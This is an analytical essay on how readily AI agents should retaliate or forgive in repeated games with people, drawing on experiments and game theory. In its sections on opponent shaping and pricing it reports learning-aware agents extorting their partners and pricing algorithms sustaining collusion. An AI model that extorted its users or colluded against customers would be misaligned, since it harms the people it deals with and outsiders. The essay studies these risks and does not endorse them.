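Cooperating throughout earns 150, so it is worthwhile only if m is at least 35/80, or about 0.44. For other continuation probabilities, the threshold of 0.35 now applies to δ × m instead of δ. If a customer can open a new account at any time, m is close to zero, however good the agent's notes are.

A person's punishments can also affect an agent's later behavior if the agent has a reliable record of them. For example, if its notes show that a supplier stopped offering discounts after a broken promise, the agent can take this into account in the next negotiation. The agent may still fail to use its notes. Luna, the store manager, needed a reminder of a policy it had written itself.

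### Retraining on what users do

A developer may later retrain an agent on records of its dealings or on users' ratings. Whether this makes the agent more or less willing to retaliate depends on what the developer selects for. Suppose some users always defect and the rest cooperate conditionally, and the developer is choosing between a version that always cooperates (ALLC) and one that plays TFT. With the conditional cooperators, both versions earn 150 points and so do the users. They differ only with the defectors:

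| | Agent always cooperates | Agent plays TFT |
|---|---|---|
| Agent earns from a defector | 0 | 68 |
| Defector earns | 185 | 105 |
| Total | 185 | 173 |

If 30% of users are defectors, the ALLC version averages 105 points and the TFT version about 125, while users average 160.5 points with ALLC and 136.5 with TFT. A developer who keeps the version that earns more will end up with an agent that retaliates, whereas keeping the version whose users earn more will lead to one that cooperates unconditionally. Selecting by user ratings would probably also favor unconditional cooperation, since people are unlikely to give a high rating to an agent that has just punished them.

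A developer could also count both the users' earnings and the agent's. Switching from ALLC to TFT raises the agent's earnings by 68 points per defector and lowers the defector's by 80. If users' earnings have weight w and the agent's have weight 1 − w, TFT wins only if 68(1 − w) > 80w, which means w must be below 0.46. Equal weights slightly favour ALLC, which never retaliates. The share of defectors doesn't affect which version wins, but the difference is harder to detect when there are fewer of them. With 1% defectors, the two versions' average earnings differ by only 0.68 points.

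The conditional cooperators have no influence on this choice, because neither version gives them a reason to punish it. Their threats matter if the developer also considers a version that always defects. That version does badly with conditional cooperators, who punish it, and well with users who cooperate unconditionally. If all users are of these two kinds, selection on the agent's earnings favours TFT only when at least 44% of them are conditional, the same threshold as for a person deciding whether to exploit an agent. Below that, it favours the version that always defects. Each person is a tiny part of that share, and their punishments change only a later version of the agent, which may never deal with them.

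### An algorithm trained on human play

An experiment by Blonski and colleagues demonstrates this route. They had 1,847 people play the indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma online. Each player earned 90 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the other player 0. Members of one group played each other. Another group played an algorithm that imitated the first group by picking one of its members at random and sampling from the moves that person had made after similar histories. The last group played an algorithm trained against the imitator to earn as much as possible, using a method related to Q-learning. Participants knew which kind of partner they had. The table shows how often, in percent, they cooperated in the first round of a supergame, excluding their first three supergames.

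| δ | With a human | With the imitator | With the profit-maximiser | Profit-maximiser's own openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 53 | 30 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 77 | 65 | 57 | 100 |

The people in the first group never played against the profit-maximiser, but their habits shaped its policy. At δ = 0.85, they presumably rewarded cooperation and punished defection often enough to make cooperation profitable, and the algorithm learned to cooperate in every opening round. At the lower values of δ, it learned never to cooperate. This change fits the theory that, for these payoffs, cooperating is the best reply to a partner equally likely to play GRIM or ALLD only when δ is above 0.583.

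After training, only the people could adapt. At the two lower values of δ, their cooperation with the profit-maximiser fell close to zero by the tenth supergame. They also cooperated less with the imitator than with each other, although the imitator responded to rewards and punishments much as a person would.

At δ = 0.85, people averaged 87 points a round against the profit-maximiser, which averaged 56. Each time a person defects on a cooperating algorithm, the gap between them grows by 120 points, so an average gap of 31 means this happened in at least 26% of rounds. The imitator, which wasn't designed to maximise anything, earned 63. The profit-maximiser's strategy was probably poorly suited to these players, because its training data came from people who thought they were playing other people. Retraining it on its real partners' moves might have made it retaliate more.

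Simulations suggest that a partner can sometimes lead a selfish learner out of mutual defection. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021), a selfish learner repeatedly tries a small change to its strategy and keeps the change if its own payoff rises. When cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2, two such learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. Most pairs cooperated when one player instead aimed for the highest joint payoff, and for equal payoffs whenever their payoffs diverged. This player began to cooperate conditionally, which eventually made cooperating the selfish learner's best response.

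A developer who retrains an agent purely on its earnings resembles the selfish learner, so users could in principle influence the agent's behavior through rewards and punishments, as the learner's partner did. But the simulated learner had a single partner with a consistent rule, while a commercial agent has many users who want different things, and most of them aren't thinking about its next version.

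### People who know they are training an AI

When people know that their choices will train an AI, some use those choices to influence what it learns. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Rejecting a low offer therefore punishes the proposer but also hurts the person who rejects it, like refusing to cooperate with someone who has defected.

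Participants responded to 24 offers, half from an AI and half from people. The researchers told some of them that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did. In a second experiment, people rejected low offers about as often when the AI would face somebody else as when they would face it themselves, so their own future earnings weren't their only motive.

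The punishment was very cheap, though. Only one of the 24 rounds counted toward payment, and it paid 5% of the stated amount, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, and less than one cent on average. The researchers also didn't explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess that rejecting low offers would teach it to make better ones.

A later experiment casts doubt on whether earlier participants had worked out a strategy. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants' responses to offers trained an AI that would later respond to offers itself, in some cases the participants' own. To make the most money, participants should have accepted every offer, because that paid immediately and would teach the AI to accept low offers later. They still rejected unfair offers. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*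 (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers after learning that their choices no longer trained anything. The researchers attribute this to habit.

In other experiments, people were less public-spirited. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* that people who trained an algorithm behaved more generously only if its later choices could harm them too. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions affected the algorithm, and found that people chose more selfishly when their data had less effect. The second result probably applies better to commercial agents, because one user's data has little effect on them.

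Most users may not pay attention to how their behavior trains an agent. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, let people choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read an explanation of how. Most agreed to the training but skipped the explanation, and then behaved like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the explanation rejected unfair offers more often, though they may have already cared more about fairness. If a company retrained its agent on such data, most of the data would come from people who weren't trying to teach the agent anything.

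### When a program extorts people

People may punish a program that can't change, even though punishment can't reform it. The best tests of this use a kind of strategy Press and Dyson discovered in 2012. A player who looks only at the last round can choose its probabilities of cooperating so that the two players' average payoffs have a fixed linear relationship, whatever the partner does. An extortionate version makes cooperation the partner's best reply but keeps most of the gain. A generous version also rewards cooperation, but the partner earns more whenever the two payoffs differ.

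Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested programs of both kinds. The strongest ones cooperated with these probabilities:

| Last round | Extortionate | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| None (first move) | 0 | 1 |
| Both cooperated | 0.692 | 1 |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 | 0.182 |
| Only the person cooperated | 0.538 | 1 |
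| Both defected | 0 | 0.364 |

Suppose joint cooperation pays 3 points each, joint defection 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If a person always cooperates with the extortionate program, the share of rounds x in which it cooperates settles where

x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x), so x ≈ 0.636.

The person then averages 0.636 × 3 ≈ 1.91 points a round and the program 0.636 × 3 + 0.364 × 5 ≈ 3.73. The program gains 2.73 points over joint defection and the person gains 0.91, a third as much. Someone who always defects gets only 1 point a round, so a person who cares only about points should cooperate every round.

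In one experiment, 60 German students each played 60 rounds without knowing whether their partner was a person or a program. They cooperated 34% of the time with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. The extortionate programs beat every opponent, but the generous ones earned over 18% more. Against the strongest extortion, cooperating 10 percentage points less often reduced a person's earnings by 1.1 euro cents a round and the program's by 2.9. The programs were fixed, so this punishment could not make them fairer.

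People tolerate extortion more when they know they are playing a machine and the game is long. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play 60 or 500 rounds against the same two strategies, one extortionate and one generous, and told only half of them that their partner was a computer. The generous program still earned more when students didn't know. When they knew and played 500 rounds, their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Over the whole game, that program averaged 2.94 points a round, compared with 2.26 for the generous one.

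Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. The students may also have noticed that their punishments had no effect. Either way, many seem to have begun treating the game as a problem to solve rather than a dispute. Few real customers will interact with an agent 500 times, and in games of 60 rounds, knowing that the opponent was a computer only removed generosity's advantage.

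Punishment can discipline an extortioner who is able to change strategy, but whether it does depends on what the extortioner stands to gain. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (*Nature Communications*, 2019) reports that extortion between people persisted when the player who finished ahead received a bonus. An AI agent's training objective could have the same effect as the bonus. If a developer rewards an agent for getting a better deal than its customers, rather than just a good one, a customer who walks away will do little to make the agent fairer through training, because walking away hurts both sides.

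### Training that takes a partner's learning into account

In ordinary training, each agent improves its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. It therefore misses the main benefit of reciprocity, which is that the partner may learn to cooperate. LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), adds this benefit to the calculation. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies and J₁ and J₂ are the two agents' expected payoffs, the first agent chooses θ₁ to maximise

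J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂J₂/∂θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the change the partner would make in one step of ordinary learning, and η is the step size. Since J₂ depends on θ₁, the first agent can affect what its partner learns.

A simplified example shows the difference. Let cooperating cost 1 point and give the other player 2. The partner cooperates in a share q of rounds. The agent responds to cooperation by cooperating with probability a, and always defects after a defection. In a long game the agent averages q(2 − a) points and the partner q(2a − 1), so a learning partner changes q by η(2a − 1). With q and η both at 0.1, the agent's payoffs are:

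| Chance of returning cooperation (a) | Agent's payoff now | Partner's q after one step | Agent's payoff after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

An ordinary learner uses the second column and stops returning cooperation, while a LOLA agent uses the last column and always returns it. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that LOLA agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

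In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that learning-aware agents extort ordinary learners, forcing them to cooperate on unequal terms much as Press and Dyson's strategies do. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more until both were cooperative. Groups that mixed ordinary and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, while groups with only learning-aware agents kept defecting. LOLA stopped producing cooperation when it looked too many steps ahead, because both agents then tried to extort each other.

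LOLA requires the partner's policy, or an estimate of it, and assumes that the partner learns by a particular rule. Meulemans and colleagues avoided these requirements by giving agents a memory that spans many games with the same partner, so that the agents could observe the partner learning. Recent work uses simpler set-ups. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents built on language models can influence each other's learning through interaction alone.

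Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, did not use separate ordinary learners. Their agents played 100-round games, half of them against each other and half against simple programs with random fixed strategies. The agents had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they had, and they learned to adapt to it within a game, without any change to their weights. Because they adapted, a new agent trained against a frozen copy of one learned to extort it. When adaptable agents trained together, each put this pressure on the other, and they ended up cooperating. They defected instead if the researchers told them at the start who their partner was, or if they never played against the simple programs.

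People who deal with a commercial agent are in much the same position as the frozen copy. They adapt from one round to the next, while the agent's weights change only when the developer retrains it. Learning-aware training could therefore produce an agent that extorts people, though none of these studies tested that. Whether it learned to extort would probably depend on how its human training partners reacted. Extortion would earn the agent less than generosity with partners like the German students, who didn't know what they were playing against, but it could earn 30% more with people who knew it was a machine and played hundreds of rounds.

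## How conditional should an agent be when it deals with people?

A developer has to decide how readily an agent should retaliate, for how long, and what should bring it back to cooperating, so that it neither extorts its customers nor lets people exploit it at its owner's expense. The right choices depend on how often cooperation fails by accident and whose interests the agent is meant to serve.

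### Slips and forgiveness

Accidents are a strong argument against Grim Trigger (GRIM). If two GRIM players each defect by mistake in 5% of rounds, the chance that they are still cooperating after ten rounds is only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Tit-for-tat (TFT) doesn't give up for good, but it can't end a quarrel by itself. In this table the first player slips in round 2 and nobody makes another mistake:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
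|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT, first player | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| TFT, second player | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Forgiving TFT, first player | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| Forgiving TFT, second player | C | C | D | C | C | C |

In the forgiving pair, the second player retaliates once, the first doesn't retaliate in turn, and both go back to cooperating. Game theorists call this forgiving strategy generous tit-for-tat. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it cooperates with probability q after the other player defects.

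If q is too high, partners can defect without losing anything by it. The standard formula for the most an agent can forgive in a long game is

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The first term deals with a partner who defects once and then cooperates again. That partner gains T − R, but meets retaliation in the next round with probability 1 − q, which costs R − S. The second term deals with a partner who always defects, and who earns T in a share q of rounds and P in the rest. That average must not exceed R. With the GPT-5.2 payoffs the two terms are 1 − 7/30 ≈ 0.77 and 13/20 = 0.65, so the limit is 0.65. (With the classic payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is only one third.)

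I would not read 0.65 as a recommendation, though.

At that level a steady defector earns exactly as much as a cooperator, and the agent earns less as a result. The next table shows average points per round in a long game. In the first column, each strategy plays a copy of itself, and each player slips 5% of the time. In the other two, it plays someone who always defects, without slips.

| Strategy | With a copy of itself | Steady defector earns | Strategy earns against the defector |
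|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 17.2 | 17 | 17 |
| TFT | 21.0 | 17 | 17 |
| Generous TFT, q = 1/3 | 27.3 | 23.7 | 11.3 |
| Generous TFT, q = 0.65 | 28.4 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | 27.8 | 27 | 8.5 |
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | 28.9 | 37 | 0 |

Forgiving one defection in three brings most of the benefit, and a partner who defects still loses more than 6 points a round. In shorter games, the agent can forgive less often. At a continuation probability of 0.8, the limit on forgiveness drops from 0.65 to 0.56 because the defector's first unpunished gain counts for more.

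Forgiving at random can be harder to exploit than forgiving by a fixed rule. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* favours tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) for games with errors and describes it as resistant to exploitation. But at these payoffs, a partner can exploit it by defecting every other round, which averages 33.5 points, compared with 30 for cooperating. Against generous TFT with q at one third, defecting every other round averages only 23.5. But people can work out a fixed rule more easily than a random one.

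Some forgiveness also does well in simulations. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) simulates competition between simple strategies in a version of the game where players take turns and sometimes make errors. Populations settled on always defect (ALLD), on GRIM, or on a cooperative mixture led by a strategy that punishes a defection once and then tries to cooperate again.

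People in noisy experiments are lenient too, but Anwar and Georgalos found that GPT-5.2 punished for longer than its human partners did. Long punishments would do more harm in a setting where orders go astray. The habit may be easy to change, since Akata and colleagues got the older GPT-4 to forgive just by mentioning that players sometimes make mistakes.

### How people treat a forgiving agent

The copies in the table can restore cooperation with each other after a mistake, but people may not respond in the way this requires. For example, if a WSLS agent defects by mistake against a patient customer who keeps cooperating, the agent will keep defecting.

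Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, tested an agent of this kind with people in a pricing game. Each firm picks a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated shoppers buy from the cheapest firm if its price is at most 4. Firms tied for the lowest price share the shoppers. Firms cooperate with each other by charging 4 and defect by undercutting. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.95.

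To find a suitable agent, Werner trained Q-learning algorithms against each other and looked for one that was profitable, hard to exploit and able to return to high prices after a deviation. He wanted the last property because real competitors experiment and make mistakes, and a GRIM agent would never return to high prices afterwards. In two-firm markets, the 100 best algorithms had all learned the same version of WSLS. It charges 4 until someone deviates, then charges 1, and returns to 4 once both firms have charged 1.

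Werner estimates that 61% of people facing this agent in the last supergame always cooperated and 10% always defected. The other 29% tried to exploit it by charging 3 whenever it was about to charge 4, and 1 otherwise. That strategy earns 180 points in one round and 30 in the next, an average of 105 a round, while always charging 4 earns 120. People may have chosen it anyway because the 180 was easier to notice than the average.

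But with two such agents and one person in the market, the same trick is profitable, averaging 100 points against 80 for cooperating. Werner also tried agents with longer and more complicated punishments that nobody could profitably exploit. Prices were lower than with WSLS in every supergame. He suggests that the complexity was the reason, which makes sense because people can learn from a punishment only if they can tell what it is for.

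### Agents in a whole population

An agent's rule may also affect how people treat each other. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models this in a population of people and AI agents who play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. (A 2024 version lists Filippo Zimmaro as first author.) Samaritan agents always cooperate. Discriminatory agents recognise whether a person is about to cooperate or defect, and do the same.

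People in the model sometimes copy the move of someone else they come across. If the other earns x points more, they copy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βx)),

where β is how strongly people imitate success. At β = 0.1, they copy someone earning one point less 48% of the time, so they barely look at the payoffs. At β = 5 they do so less than 1% of the time.

In a game where a cooperator loses 1 point to give the other player 2, Samaritan agents cooperate with everybody. People still earn more by defecting, so Samaritans help only by setting an example. A discriminatory agent always does what the person does, so it sets no example and helps by making cooperation more rewarding. If these agents make up a share α of the population, a cooperator earns 2α − 1 points more per encounter than a defector, which is positive once α exceeds one half.

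For a very large population, the model's equations give the share of agents needed before all the people end up cooperating:

| Imitation strength β | Samaritan agents needed (%) | Discriminatory agents needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 63 | 50 |
| 5 | 99 | 50 |

(The Samaritan figures follow from the paper's general formula, which simplifies to 1 − e^(−β) here. The paper's own simplified version contains an algebra mistake.) Unconditional agents do better where people copy each other without much regard to success, and conditional agents do better where people strongly favor whichever strategy is more successful. Simulations with 100 people show the same pattern.

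The model makes favorable assumptions about both kinds of agent. Samaritans work only if people follow a machine's example, but many participants in experiments have exploited cooperative machines instead. Discriminatory agents read intentions perfectly in the main model, whereas a real one would sometimes punish the wrong person. The model also leaves out the Samaritans' losses, which somebody would have to bear.

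Experiments with real groups have had mixed results. According to a review, *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a few undercover bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation, especially if they are spread widely through a network. But in one experiment, groups with identifiable bots did no better than all-human groups, and in another, undercover bots failed to raise cooperation whether they always cooperated or reciprocated. A bot that openly suggested linking up with cooperators and dropping defectors succeeded. Its rule is also conditional, but it works by changing who deals with whom, so the bot never has to defect.

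### Habits that carry over to other people

People who deal with agents all day may carry the same habits into their dealings with other people. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this in two experiments with 4,171 Americans. Participants first played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a human. In both cases the partner was a program that played tit-for-tat (TFT), always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. Participants then played ten rounds with a new, human partner.

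Harrell and Traeger report odds ratios, which the table converts into the chance of cooperating early in the second game for someone who would otherwise have cooperated half the time.

| First partner | Study 1 (%) | Study 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Played TFT, not at random | 76 | 66 |
| Always cooperated, instead of playing at random | 65 | 62 |
| Described as a bot, not a human | 32 | 43 |

Both the partner's conduct and its label affected how people treated the next human they played with. People whose partner had been labelled a bot cooperated less with the next human, however that partner had behaved, seemingly in part because they felt less empathy towards a bot from the start.

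In the first study, people who had met a bot were also more likely to suspect that their second partner wasn't real. That study also paired people who had had the same kind of first partner, so two people who had just played with a defecting bot could reinforce each other's pessimism. The second study is the better guide because it paired people at random, which removed the difference in suspicion and made most of the effects smaller.

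There the benefit of a TFT partner had worn off by round 5 of the new game, and the benefit of an unconditional cooperator by round 3. The harm from a constant defector did not appear until round 4, but then it lasted. GRIM was not tested, but once a single slip triggers a GRIM agent, it plays exactly like a constant defector, so it could have the same effect on people who had meant to cooperate.

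TFT did slightly better than unconditional cooperation in both studies, though the confidence intervals overlap. The effect sizes are also hard to interpret because the analysis adjusts for how much participants cooperated in the first game, which their first partner had influenced.

The effect of the label may depend on the setting. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026), an earlier version of the group experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, found that cooperative norms persisted into a later Prisoner's Dilemma equally well whether people thought the bot in their group was an AI or a human. Those participants had played mostly with other people and saw only group totals, so they had less machine behavior to react to.

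### Whom the agent serves

Retaliation makes most sense for an agent that represents one party against another. If a supplier keeps breaking its promises to a retailer's purchasing agent, an agent that keeps cooperating gives away the retailer's money. People also don't seem to resent some self-interest, since an agent told to put its own interests slightly ahead got about as much cooperation as a human did.

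An assistant that works for the user is in a different position. Suppose someone asks it to plan a trip and then cancels, three times in a row. In a repeated game that might count as defection, and a tit-for-tat assistant would put less effort into the fourth plan. But the assistant's purpose is to benefit the user, and punishing the user defeats that purpose. The assistant may still refuse to help with something harmful, but that limit should be the same for every user, whatever their record.

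The same assistant might reasonably use a conditional strategy with others on the user's behalf, for example by not rebooking a plumber who twice failed to turn up. Even then, GRIM is a poor choice, because the user has to live with the broken relationship. The user should probably decide whether to end a relationship permanently, much as humans reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker. Anthropic's shopkeeper had the reverse problem of behaving like a helpful assistant, which made it too accommodating for the job.

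Even a conditional agent can serve the group better than it serves its owner. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021), 309 participants played in three-firm markets where each firm charged either a high or a low price. If all three charged the high price, each earned 800 points. If any firm charged the low price, those charging the high price earned nothing, and a firm that was the only one to charge the low price earned 1,440. In some markets an algorithm made one firm's decisions, and an inactive participant received that firm's earnings. The algorithm charged the high price in the first round, then chose it with a probability equal to the share of rivals that had charged it in the previous round.

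When participants weren't told whether an algorithm was present, firms in the last supergame chose the high price 51% of the time in markets with an algorithm and 22% in markets without one, excluding the opening and closing rounds. When participants were told, the rates were 38% and 28%, and the difference was not significant. An earlier version of the paper, *Hybrid collusion*, found no significant effect in markets with four firms.

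Firms with the algorithm earned significantly less than their rivals. The rule is probably too lenient for three players, because when one rival charges the high price and the other undercuts, the algorithm still charges the high price half the time. Each firm would like such an agent in the market but would prefer that a competitor use it. Participants put the chance that an algorithm had been present at 46% on average when one had been and 58% when one had not, apparently because they associated cooperation with people.

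### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation between firms is bad news for their customers. In Werner's game, firms that all charge 4 take 240 points a round from the shoppers, compared with 60 if they all charge 1. These were the average prices for each mix of people and algorithms, over all supergames for the markets with people:

| Firms in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
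| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

Two algorithms come close to charging the monopoly price. An algorithm and a person keep prices about as high as two people do. Adding an algorithm to a market with two people seems to lower prices, probably because both people have to coordinate with it at the same time and usually fail. However, the difference from a market with three people is only weakly significant.

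In practice, managers choose whether to use such software. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 participants play in two-firm markets and gave 200 of them that choice, using Werner's algorithm. One group could hand over all pricing for a supergame. Another could get recommendations and override them in any round. The average prices were:

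| | First supergame | Fifth supergame |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm available | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Can hand over pricing | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Can get recommendations | 2.1 | 2.2 |

By the end, prices were highest where nobody could use the algorithm. Participants often failed to adopt it together, undercut it or overrode its advice. They were also more willing to follow its advice to punish than its advice to return to high prices afterwards. Human control is usually meant to stop an agent from doing harm, but here it protected shoppers because people were worse at colluding than the algorithm.

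The forgiveness that makes an agent a good partner can therefore harm shoppers when the partners are competing firms. Where firms expect to compete for a long time and sometimes make mistakes, forgiveness keeps prices high. Shoppers there would probably be better off with GRIM pricing agents, since one slip would start a price war that never ended. In theory, though, forgiveness does make collusion harder to sustain. In this game, GRIM can hold the price at 4 if the continuation probability is at least 1/3, while the algorithm's one-round punishment can do so only if it is at least 2/3.

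### From the laboratory to deployed agents

Werner cites field evidence on pricing software. In a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, margins in two-firm markets rose only once both stations had adopted an algorithm. This matches his own results, although Assad and colleagues could not observe the algorithms. Werner also cites work on the Dutch online retailer bol.com, where outcomes varied with the number of algorithms in the market. In one sample of companies that sell repricing tools to online merchants, 44% used simple methods such as fixed rules. A regulator could read such a rule to see how the software responds to a price cut.

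These studies concern firms that compete with each other. Anthropic's office shop, Luna's store and Walmart's talks with suppliers are more relevant, because people there deal with the same agent repeatedly. But each account covers a single business and doesn't compare a forgiving agent with a strict one, so we can't tell whether another rule would have worked better.

Laboratory games also leave out things that matter in a shop. A customer can leave, which punishes an agent without any defection, or come back under another name. Neither side knows how likely they are to deal with each other again. Above all, people may disagree about what counts as defecting. A late payment might be a mistake, a tactic or the bank's fault, and an agent that can ask why it was late has a better option than forgiving a fixed share of late payments at random.

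A company could test much of this by randomly assigning its customers to agents that differ only in how they respond to a broken agreement. One agent might withdraw discretionary discounts after the first breach, another after the second, and a third never. The company would compare later breaches, repeat purchases and complaints. It would need to tell customers the rule in advance and record how many breaches were honest mistakes.
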